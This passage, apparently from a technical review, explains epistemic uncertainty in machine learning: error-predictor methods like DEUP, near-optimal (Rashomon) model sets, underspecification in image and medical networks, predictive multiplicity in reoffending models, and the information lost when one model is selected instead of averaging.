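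A forecast of 0.5 for coin A loses exactly 1 bit on every toss, whether or not the coin is fair, so the learner can't measure the gap between this forecast and the best one from any number of held-out losses alone. It must also estimate the noise, which here is the coin's entropy, from the outcomes.

DEUP has an advantage when the model class does not contain the true function. Suppose someone draws many samples of 100 points from the curve and fits a straight line to each. At x = 0, the variance of the lines' predictions is about 0.001, but the excess risk is about 0.11. With 10,000 points per sample, the variance falls to 0.00001 while the excess risk stays the same. Uncertainty measures based on disagreement among models would therefore be close to zero even though the prediction is wrong. But the errors on held-out data are large at x = 0, so a second model can learn to predict them if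 its class is flexible enough.

The same problem can affect a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lahlou and colleagues point out that if all the networks make the same systematic error, measuring their disagreement will not reveal it.

One test of DEUP used a network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of object. The test took pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten, and compared the predicted uncertainty for each picture with the network's actual loss. The rank correlation was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for a deep ensemble, the best of the four rival methods. At telling house numbers from ordinary photographs, DEUP and the ensemble both scored 0.933, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

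DEUP relied partly on existing methods in this test. Its second model took as inputs a variance estimate from one of the rival methods and an estimate of how common such images were in the training data. It was also trained on errors from networks whose training data had left out some of the ten classes. The results come from DEUP's developers and from three training runs, so they support a modest improvement in ranking errors, not a general superiority over ensembles.

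A second application is searching for the highest point of an unknown function when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. The learner has no data to hold out, so it tests the current model on each new measurement before adding that measurement to the training data. Retraining then lowers the error at that point, so errors recorded before retraining are a poor guide to the current model's errors. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model information about the training data as well as the input, and found that the input alone was not enough. In three runs on a standard ten-dimensional test function with many false peaks, DEUP consistently reached the highest point, while a common Bayesian method got stuck.

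### Random starting weights and other sources

The definition of ĥ as the model with the lowest empirical risk suggests that the training data determine it. For coins they do, since the best-fitting value is always the share of heads. A neural network, however, starts from random weights and receives its examples in a random order, and different runs on the same data can end at different models. Jiménez and colleagues call this procedural uncertainty and observe that it would persist even with infinite data. It is one of five sources of epistemic uncertainty on their list:

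- Approximation error is the distance from the best model in the class to the truth, or the class gap.
- Estimation bias is a systematic distance between the best model in the class and the average model that training produces.
- Data uncertainty is the variation that comes from having drawn one training set and not another.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation due to random starting weights, data order and similar choices.
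- Distributional uncertainty comes from a difference between the data used for training and the cases that the model meets later.

Data uncertainty, procedural uncertainty and estimation bias all contribute to the estimation gap. Estimation bias often comes from regularisation, which deliberately favours simpler or more cautious models. Suppose a learner adds ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails to every record of tosses. If the coin's probability of heads is 0.75, the learner's average estimate after two real tosses is 0.52. Estimates from different pairs of tosses are close together, between 0.45 and 0.55, but all are far from 0.75. After 1,000 tosses, the average estimate is 0.745. Jiménez and colleagues think this kind of bias deserves more attention in deep learning, where the model classes are so rich that approximation error hardly matters.

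To separate the variation caused by random starts from the variation caused by the choice of training data, the experiment used an artificial problem that could supply any number of training sets. It compared the spread of predictions from 200 networks, ten with different random starts on each of 20 training sets, with the spread from an ordinary deep ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble underestimated the total variation because its members all learn from the same data and their disagreement therefore reflects only the random starts. The other methods tested, including ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of the data, also underestimated it.

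Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat current estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This is sound advice, since an estimate doesn't cover the sources of error that its method leaves out. But an individual prediction can still be less wrong than the estimate suggests. Coin A's forecast, for example, can be exactly right while the learner's uncertainty is large.

### What more data of the same kind can reduce

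More data shrink the estimation gap, and the gap disappears in the limit if the learner is consistent, meaning that it converges to h*. The part of the gap caused by random starts can remain, however, if training regularly stops at models that are not the best in the class. More data do not shrink the class gap if the class stays the same.

Lahlou and colleagues add the qualification that a neural network's class gap can shrink with extra data. The models that a network can reach in practice depend on its training procedure as well as its design, and that procedure often responds to the data, for instance by stopping when performance on held-out examples no longer improves. Extra examples from a region where the network does badly may therefore let it learn shapes that were previously out of reach, which in effect changes the class.

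Error is harder to predict on inputs unlike those used in training. Suppose a learner trains on inputs between −1 and 1 and must then predict outcomes for inputs between 1 and 2. The best line for the training range has an average excess risk of 4.8 on the new range, and more examples from the old range will not lower it. Straight lines can still fit the new range well, because the curve is almost straight there, and a line trained on that range could bring the excess risk down to 0.006.

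A learner who fits a + bx + cx² does much better. The true curve has this form, so data from the training range determine it everywhere. After 100 examples, the expected excess risk at x = 2 is about 0.016, more than 50 times the average within the training range, but it falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Neural networks are not restricted to such a fixed form, so two of them can make identical predictions between −1 and 1 and differ widely at x = 2. More data from the training range could not distinguish between them.

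In these examples, the inputs change but the curve stays the same. If the relation between inputs and outcomes also changes, as when someone swaps the coin between tosses, even the ideal predictor for the training data may be wrong for the new cases.

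## The set of models that fit the data almost equally well

Two neural networks that agree throughout the training range can differ widely outside it, and training returns only one. To find out what the alternatives would have predicted, one can study every model that does nearly as well as the fitted one. The idea comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. The name refers to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes how Breiman trained a neural network 100 times on data with three input features, each time from different random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture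 of the data.

Breiman worried mainly about explanations. If several models fit equally well and each suggests a different account of how the data arose, an analyst has no grounds for believing the account suggested by the model they happened to fit. Later researchers extended this worry to predictions.

### A class, a data set, a loss and a tolerance

The near-optimal set, which the literature calls the Rashomon set, contains every model in the class whose empirical risk is at most ε above that of the fitted model:

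S(ε) = {h in the class : R_emp(h) ≤ R_emp(ĥ) + ε}

If the loss is the error rate and ε is 0.01, the set contains all models whose accuracy on the training data is within one percentage point of the best. The notation often shows only the model class and the tolerance ε, but the set also depends on the loss function and the data set, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out.

Some papers define the set differently. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, also define a "true" set, which contains the models whose population risk is close to that of the best model in the class. Nobody can compute this set, because the population risk is unknown. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict injury severity.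 The set then contains every model that is at most slightly worse than the flowchart.

The tolerance, ε, is the least obvious of the four choices. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, argue that it should usually be above zero, because a model with slightly higher training error may do better on new cases. They recommend making ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. An analyst can estimate how large ε needs to be from confidence intervals for the error on new data.

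### The near-optimal set and the posterior for the two coins

A near-optimal set with a fixed tolerance does not reflect the amount of data. Coins A and B have the same empirical risk at every α, so a tolerance of 0.03 bits allows the same values of α for both, from about 0.4 to 0.6. But the posterior is far more concentrated in that range for coin B than for coin A.

The connection between the two is exact for log loss. With n examples and losses in bits,

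p(D | h) / p(D | ĥ) = 2^(−n · (R_emp(h) − R_emp(ĥ)))

At the edge of the set, where α = 0.6, this ratio is 0.96 for coin A's two tosses and practically zero for coin B's 1,000. The tolerance has to shrink as the data grow if the same minimum ratio is to apply to both coins. For example, a tolerance of 3/n bits keeps every model that gave the data at least one eighth of the probability the fitted model did. This keeps values of α from 0.03 to 0.97 for coin A and from 0.47 to 0.53 for coin B.

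Even then, the set has a sharp cutoff and doesn't weight its models. With a tolerance of 0.03 bits, it includes 0.60 but excludes 0.61, although the data barely distinguish them, and it treats 0.60 the same as 0.50. A posterior declines smoothly and gives each model a weight, so it can produce an averaged prediction, whereas the set gives only a range. However, the near-optimal set doesn't need a prior, as a posterior does, and it works directly with losses such as the error rate, which are not the logarithm of a probability.

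People often represent a posterior by a sample of models drawn from it. Marx and colleagues warn that such a sample can understate how much the predictions conflict, because it will not contain every competing model. A model with good accuracy and unusual predictions belongs to the near-optimal set even if its posterior weight is small, so a sample may miss it.

### Two features that nearly coincide

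Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the features x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The weights with the lowest population risk under squared loss are (0.5, 0.5).

Changing the weights to (0.5 + a, 0.5 − a) changes each prediction by a(x₁ − x₂). The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the population risk rises by 0.02a². With a tolerance of 0.02, a can take any value from −1 to 1, so the weights range from (−0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, −0.5). Increasing the first feature lowers the prediction at one extreme and raises it strongly at the other.

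All these models predict 1 at the input (1, 1), but at (1, −1) they predict 2a, which can be anything from −2 to 2. Ordinary test data would not show this disagreement. If the features follow a normal distribution, x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.14, so an input where the difference is 2 lies 14 standard deviations from the mean.

The set is narrow in the other direction. Raising both weights by b changes the prediction by b(x₁ + x₂), which adds 3.98b² to the risk, so b cannot exceed 0.07. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than the difference between them.

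More data of the same kind help, but slowly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the least-squares estimate of a has a standard error of about 0.7 after 100 examples and 0.07 after 10,000. With uncorrelated features, 100 examples would give a standard error of 0.07. A single measurement at (1, −1) improves the estimate of a as much as 200 ordinary examples.

If the correlation is exactly 1, the two features are equal in every example and *a* has no effect on the risk, so no amount of data of the same kind can distinguish the models. A Bayesian learner whose prior makes *a* independent of the sum of the weights would have the same distribution over *a* after training as before. In Young's terms, only data from elsewhere can remove this kind of epistemic uncertainty.

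Nearly identical features are common in genetics, where many variants are so strongly correlated that researchers sort them into clusters and keep one representative of each. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built 1,000 scores that predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants and that differed in the choice of representatives. All had similar accuracy for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied far more for participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so accuracy for British participants was almost no help in choosing a score for the other group.

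### Equal on held-out data, different elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equal held-out performance but different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers already knew that neural networks have many equally good solutions. The new question was how this affects networks used under conditions unlike those of their test data.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong behaviour lowers error on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis, so any model with the lowest possible error on such data would use them, and retraining would reproduce the defect. With underspecification, a model without the defect does just as well on held-out data, and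 arbitrary details of the training run determine which model it produces.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random choices. They checked that the models were equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a known way.

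For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, further on ImageNet. The BiT copies differed in their seed and in how their starting weights were set for this last stage of training. One stress test applied distortions such as pixelation and blur to the ImageNet test pictures, at the highest of several strengths. The other used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

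| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures also did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. On ObjectNet, the correlation was clearly positive for BiT but not for ResNet-50.

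Most of the drop in accuracy was nevertheless common to all copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. Underspecification explains the differences between copies but not the large drop they shared. D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge other researchers' finding that larger models trained on more data tend to improve on both ordinary tests and stress tests. The table is consistent with this, since BiT beat ResNet-50 in every row. Ordinary accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between training procedures even when it is useless for choosing between two runs of the same procedure.

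Average accuracy also hides disagreement about individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They disagreed on 25% of ordinary pictures of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet itself. Some of that increase is expected, because models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong labels.

In the medical case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting weights at the last stage of training. They were trained on pictures from four types of camera and stress-tested on pictures from a fifth. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera's 287 pictures than on the standard test's 3,712. Smaller test sets make results vary more, but a statistical test that accounted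 for this still found the extra variation unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). For two of the copies, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth type of camera could not have used the standard test to choose a copy.

The evidence from a second medical network, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of the network across four groups of patients with different skin types. The variation between copies was hard to attribute to chance in only one group (p = 0.03), and one such result among four is not surprising.

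Hsu and Calmon later updated Breiman's experiment with networks that classify photographs, news articles and city sounds. For each task, they show an input that models with statistically indistinguishable performance scored very differently. Their examples confirm that such conflicts occur in several kinds of data, but a few striking inputs are not enough to estimate how common the conflicts are.

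### Ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon capacity

Marx and colleagues proposed two ways to count conflicting predictions, and illustrate them with 100 cases that have two yes-or-no features. The outcome is positive when exactly one feature is present, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot get all four groups right. The best it can do is to be wrong about one, and there are four ways to do so:

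| Features (x₁, x₂) | True outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

All four models are right about 75 cases, so they belong to the near-optimal set even if the tolerance is zero. Suppose training returns Model 1. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one rival in the set would classify differently:

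ambiguity = (1/n) Σ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ ĥ(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here the ambiguity is 100%, since Model 4 disagrees with Model 1 about (0, 0), Model 3 about (0, 1), Model 2 about (1, 0) and all three about (1, 1). Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single rival replaced the fitted model:

discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ ĥ(xᵢ)]

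Each rival differs from Model 1 in two of the four groups, so the discrepancy is 50%.

Accuracy limits discrepancy, because when two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong. They therefore cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues express this as a bound of 2R_emp(ĥ) + ε. In the example it is 2 × 25% + 0, or 50%, which equals the discrepancy. If the fitted model were wrong in 1% of cases and the tolerance were 1%, no rival could change more than 3% of the predictions. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different rivals can change the predictions for different people.

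Both measures take a worst case. In *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) also use obscurity, which is the share of conflicting predictions averaged over the rivals. For Model 1 it is 50%. They calculate their measures from a finite pool of fitted models because examining every model in the class is not feasible. A pool gives only a lower limit for the two worst-case measures, since a model outside it might conflict more.

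Hsu and Calmon object that counting disagreements in predicted class can exaggerate small differences. If one model gives a person a 49% chance of repaying a loan and another gives 51%, a 50% threshold leads to opposite decisions even though the forecasts are almost identical. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) avoids this by counting only changes in predicted probability of at least a chosen size δ. With δ = 0.1, the two forecasts do not conflict.

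Hsu and Calmon's own solution, Rashomon capacity, needs no such threshold. For a single case, each model in the near-optimal set gives a probability forecast, and the models are assigned weights that sum to one. The spread of the forecasts is their weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weighted average forecast. If C is the largest spread, in bits, that any choice of weights produces, the Rashomon capacity is 2 to the power of C. It is 1 if all models give the same forecast, and it equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model is certain of it.

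For two models and two classes, forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 give a capacity of 1.0002, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 give 1.45, and forecasts of 0 and 1 give 2. In the table above, every group receives both answers, so if we treat each model's output as a forecast of 0 or 1, the capacity is 2 for every case. Hsu and Calmon prove that, however large the set is, some subset with no more models than there are classes is enough to determine the capacity for a case.

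The spread in this definition is the mutual information of the previous section, computed with different weights. With posterior weights, it is much larger for coin A than for coin B. But at a tolerance of 0.03 bits, both coins have the same near-optimal set and therefore the same capacity C, about 0.03 bits. The capacity measures how much the predictions of acceptable models can differ, and it reflects the amount of data only if the tolerance is set according to that amount.

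### How often models of reoffending disagree

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to COMPAS, an American data set for predicting whether a defendant will offend again. They found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction could change depending on which linear classifier within 1% of the best accuracy was used. These figures are exact for linear classifiers because the search covered all of them rather than a sample.

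Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, examined a different class of models on the same data. A rule list is a short chain of if-then statements, in this case at most three. At a tolerance of 1%, the ambiguity was 29% and the discrepancy 11%. With a wider tolerance, the models could conflict more. One list, with an accuracy of 62.5%, uses juvenile felonies, the current charge and the number of prior offences. Another, with an accuracy of 60.9%, uses sex, age and juvenile crimes. Their predictions differ for 32.5% of people.

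A more recent study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), reports less conflict. They used data from RisCanvi, a system that has supported decisions in Catalan prisons since 2009. Their records covered about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, each with 43 features of the inmate. The models were scoring systems that add up whole-number points to predict whether a person would return to prison for a new offence within five years. Singh and Castillo tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

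A search starting from ten runs of an optimisation program found 78 models that were within 1% of the best training performance found in each run and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Two of these models drawn at random gave a randomly chosen person the same prediction with probability 91%, and nearly 70% of people received the same prediction from all 78. Disagreements in prediction were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold. Yet the points that the models assigned to individual features varied widely.

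Equally accurate models need not agree this often. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest average agreement that a pool of models can have, given its average error rate. The models their search started from were wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019. By their formula, 78 models with that error rate could agree in as few as 54% of comparisons. The models in the study agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

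Singh and Castillo contrast their result with the earlier findings on COMPAS, but part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. If nearly 70% of people receive a unanimous prediction, slightly more than 30% do not, which is the pool's ambiguity. This is below the 44% for linear classifiers on COMPAS and about the same as the 29% for rule lists. The average agreement of 91% looks more reassuring because one model that predicts differently from the rest barely lowers it.

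The 78 models are also only part of the near-optimal set. Singh and Castillo did not check for each person whether some other acceptable model would reverse the prediction, and they leave that to future work. They also required that a worse record on any feature never lower a person's score. This requirement and the one on error rates excluded models that Marx and colleagues would have counted, which may be one reason for the agreement. The study does show that many models with very different scoring rules can make mostly the same predictions, but this does not settle whether the remaining conflicts are fair to the people concerned.

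This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' findings. Singh and Castillo tested their models on people released from the same prison system a few years later, not on inputs chosen to differ from the training data. The correlated features show how models can make almost identical predictions in the first kind of test and conflicting ones in the second.

### Why noisy data tend to enlarge the set

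Predictions about people's futures are noisy, and noise makes it harder to tell good models from slightly worse ones. Suppose someone records each yes-or-no outcome wrongly with probability ρ. A model with a true error rate of e then has a measured error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. If ρ is 0.2, error rates of 10% and 11.5% become 26% and 26.9%. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, so a tolerance of one point now admits the second model. Any fixed tolerance admits at least as many models as it would without the noise.

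Semenova and colleagues describe a longer route that includes the analyst's own decisions. Noise first increases the variance of the loss. For the model whose error rate rises from 10% to 26%, the variance of the 0–1 loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. This makes training error a less reliable guide to performance on new data. The analyst sees the gap between training and held-out error and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees. In that class, a larger fraction of the models perform almost as well as the best one.

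Semenova and colleagues call this fraction the Rashomon ratio. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it is larger for shallower trees, and they found the same pattern in 19 data sets. When they added noise to four real data sets, the best tree depth fell, as their account predicts.

A simpler class can have a larger ratio but a smaller set of near-optimal models, because it contains fewer models in total. Semenova and colleagues therefore add a second argument, for an analyst who keeps the same class. They measure how much the predictions of near-optimal models differ on average, and show that this difference tends to grow as the labels become noisier. More varied predictions suggest that the set may contain more models, but do not prove it.

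Later papers differ in how firmly they attribute the Rashomon effect to noise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) presents noise as the cause, while *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls this one theory. The 2024 paper adds that most real tabular data sets seem to have many good models, but that cases with extremely few are easy to construct.

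The more cautious wording is better, because noise is not the only cause. In the table of four linear classifiers, the features determine the outcome completely, but the ambiguity is still 100% because linear classifiers are too simple for the task. In the example with a correlation of exactly 1, the weights would remain undetermined even without noise, because the two features never vary separately. Noise does still link the two kinds of uncertainty, because a learner needs more examples to reduce epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is higher.

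### Counting predictions instead of weights

A sceptic could reply that many members of a near-optimal set are the same function written with different weights. For example, the 100 hidden units in a layer of a neural network can be arranged in 100! equivalent orders, a number with 158 digits. If each order counted as a separate model, every large network would have an enormous near-optimal set, and the size of the set would not measure uncertainty.

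Semenova and colleagues address this by counting distinct patterns of predictions. They define a model's pattern as the list of its predictions for all the training inputs, and treat models with the same pattern as one. In the table of linear classifiers, infinitely many choices of weights achieve the best accuracy, but they produce only 4 of the 14 patterns that linear classifiers can produce on those inputs, so 29% of the patterns are near-optimal.

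Counting this way makes some sets of models look less diverse, but not others. The Catalan models look very diverse when compared by their points for each feature, but much less so when compared by their predictions. Any two copies of ResNet-50 disagree on 16% of ordinary pictures, so they cannot be one function written in different ways.

The count also depends on which inputs it includes. When the two features have a correlation of exactly 1, the models with weights (0.5 + a, 0.5 − a) make identical predictions for every training example, so they count as one model on the training data. At the input (1, −1), however, they predict 2a, which can be any number because a no longer affects the risk. An analyst who expects such inputs therefore has to compare the models' predictions there as well.

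## The argument that selecting one model discards information

Training returns 0.5 for both coin A and coin B. Someone who receives only that value cannot tell whether it came from two tosses or 1,000. The difference matters for some questions, such as the earlier one about ten heads in a row. The plug-in answer is about 0.001 for either coin, while the averaged answer is 0.038 for A and 0.00102 for B.

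The general argument against keeping a single model has four premises:

1. The data leave several models standing.
2. Those models give different answers to some question of interest.
3. The selected model does not record its rivals or how well the data support them.
4. Some later use needs that record.

If all four premises are true, selecting one model discards information that someone will need. They are true of coin A when the question is how likely ten heads in a row are. A chance of heads of 0.25 or 0.75 fits the two tosses nearly as well as 0.5 does, but the probability of ten heads is about one in a million with the first value and about one in 18 with the second. For coin B, the first premise is almost false.

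The second premise often holds in economics. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites a study by Durlauf and colleagues of whether executions deter murder. Depending on what the model assumed about homicide, the estimate ranged from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved. An analyst who fitted only one of these models could have reported a clear effect in either direction. Steel objects that selection methods ignore the evidence for the alternatives and so typically understate uncertainty. He accepts selection when the question is which model is true and the candidates are known to include the true one. This exception does not cover forecasting inflation, which is not a question about any particular model.

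### What the data-processing lemma proves

A lemma by Xu and Raginsky covers the general case. Let D be the data, ĥ the fitted model and y an outcome to predict. R(y | D) is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach using the data, and R(y | ĥ) is the lowest that any rule can reach using only the fitted model. Training computes ĥ from D, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with y. Then, for every loss function,

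R(y | ĥ) ≥ R(y | D)

To prove this, take the best rule for predicting y from ĥ. Someone with the data can run the training procedure, drawing new random numbers if it needs any, and apply the rule to the resulting model. This model may differ from ĥ, but it is related to the data and the outcome in the same way, so the expected loss is the same. Someone with the data can therefore always do as well as someone with only the fitted model, and may do better by using the data in another way.

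The two sides are equal if ĥ is a sufficient summary, meaning that someone who knows ĥ can learn nothing more about y from the data. The proof then also works in the other direction, because a person with only ĥ can generate imitation data that have the same relationship to y as the real data, and apply the best rule for such data.

For the coins, a user can reconstruct the posterior from the fitted value only if they also know the number of tosses. If there were 1,000 tosses, a fitted value of 0.5 means 500 heads, which determines the whole posterior. Storing the number of tosses with the fitted value would solve the problem.

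Suppose a stranger picks coin A or coin B at random and reports only the value 0.5. The best available probability that the next ten tosses all land heads is then 0.020, halfway between the figures for the two coins. This forecast has an expected log loss of 0.140 bits. For someone who knows which coin was picked, the expected loss averages 0.123 bits over the two coins, so not knowing the coin adds 0.017 bits. For the next toss alone, not knowing the coin adds no expected loss, because 0.5 is the right forecast for both coins.

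For log loss, the increase in expected loss from keeping only the fitted model equals the mutual information between the outcome and the data, given that model. The lemma shows only that this increase cannot be negative, so it could be zero or too small to matter.

The lemma also compares the best possible rules, which a person may be unable to compute even with all the data. It doesn't count storage or computing time as losses. Its expectations are averages over the data sets and outcomes that the prior predicts, so a person with a bad prior may do worse with the data than without them.

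The lemma applies to anything computed from the data, including an averaged prediction, and not only to model selection. The averaged forecast for the next toss is 0.5 for both coins, and a person who stores only that forecast has lost as much as one who stores only the fitted value. Someone who keeps the training data has discarded nothing, since they can fit the rival models later. This is practical for coin tosses but less so for a large neural network, where refitting takes a lot of computation and the people who use the model often have no access to the data.

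### How much a plug-in prediction loses

After three heads in three tosses, the fitted probability of heads is 1, so the plug-in rule gives tails a probability of 0. The averaged prediction gives tails a probability of 1/5. If the fourth toss lands tails, the log loss is 2.32 bits for the averaged prediction and infinite for the plug-in prediction. If a coin can land both ways, a record of any length has some chance of being all heads or all tails, so the plug-in rule's expected log loss on the next toss is infinite.

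This failure comes from the plug-in rule, not from missing information. Someone who knows there were three tosses can calculate the 1/5 forecast from the fitted value.

Other loss functions penalize the plug-in forecast less. Under squared loss, the excess risk after three tosses, averaged over the uniform prior, is 0.056 for the plug-in forecast and 0.033 for the averaged one. After 1,000 tosses, the two figures differ by 0.2%. Under 0–1 loss there is no difference, because both rules predict whichever side has come up more often.

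For numerical outcomes, the standard example is a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a known variance σ². The learner has n measurements with average x̄. The plug-in forecast for the next measurement is a normal distribution with mean x̄ and variance σ². With a uniform prior over μ, the averaged forecast has the same mean but a larger variance, σ²(1 + 1/n), because it adds the learner's uncertainty about μ to the noise.

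If the forecast has mean c and variance v, its expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by

½ [ln(v/σ²) + (σ² + (c − μ)²)/v − 1]

in nats. The squared distance between x̄ and μ averages σ²/n. Putting v = σ² therefore gives an average excess of 1/(2n) for the plug-in forecast. With v = σ²(1 + 1/n), the middle term averages exactly 1, which leaves ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for the averaged forecast.

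| Measurements | Plug-in | Averaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 0.00002 |

For large n, the advantage of averaging is about 1/(4n²). With ten times as many measurements, the excess loss of either forecast falls to about a tenth of its previous value, and the advantage of averaging to about a hundredth.

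The averaged forecast does better whatever the true mean is, so the result does not depend on believing the uniform prior. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, credit this result to a 1975 paper by Aitchison and say that plug-in forecasts were the conventional wisdom until then. Kuboki explains that the plug-in forecast is weak because it treats the estimate as the true value, which can seriously understate the spread of outcomes.

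Averaging under a uniform prior is not always best either. When a forecast covers three or more unknown means at once, another prior gives a lower expected loss whatever the true means are. George and colleagues credit Komaki with discovering this in 2001.

Akaike pointed out in 1978 that averaging predictions over a distribution of models gives a lower expected log loss than predicting with one model drawn at random from that distribution. In the normal example, a model drawn from the posterior has an average excess loss of 1/n, twice that of the fitted model, because the draw adds its own error to the error of x̄. This comparison is relevant to neural networks because the random seed helps determine which of many good models training returns.

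The averaged forecast in the normal example is a single normal distribution, but it is not one of the candidates, which all have variance σ². Storing n is enough to construct it. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) studies forecasts of this kind and shows that widening a plug-in forecast can lower its expected log loss. If the loss instead swaps the roles of the true distribution and the forecast in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the paper shows that the best Bayesian forecast is a plug-in forecast, so the case for averaging depends on how the user scores predictions.

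The excess loss also depends on the input. In a linear regression with known noise, the calculation is the same except that the input's leverage replaces 1/n. Leverage is the variance of the fitted prediction at that input divided by the noise variance. Its average over the training inputs is d/n, where d is the number of weights. In the model with two features whose correlation is 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 training examples, the average leverage is 0.02. At that leverage, both forecasts have an excess loss of about 0.01 nats. At the unusual input (1, −1), the leverage is 2, and the excess loss is 1 nat for the plug-in forecast and 0.55 for the averaged one. A test on ordinary inputs would therefore show almost no benefit from averaging.

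### Averaging over models of a liver disease

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, tested the argument on real data, in one example from a 1974–1984 clinical trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The task was to predict survival from 14 patient characteristics and whether the patient had received the drug on trial. The candidate models were regressions on different subsets of these 15 predictors.

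Stepwise selection, which drops weak predictors one at a time, produced a model with six predictors. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006), a set of slides on the article, reports that this was also the most probable model, but with only 17% of the posterior probability. A model that other researchers had chosen by hand had 5%.

The selected model leaves out both the drug and a measurement of a liver enzyme. For each predictor, Hoeting and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the models that include it. They found a 22% probability that the enzyme matters for survival and a 2% probability that the drug does. The data are inconclusive about the enzyme but give evidence that the drug has no effect. Someone who sees only the selected model cannot tell these two cases apart.

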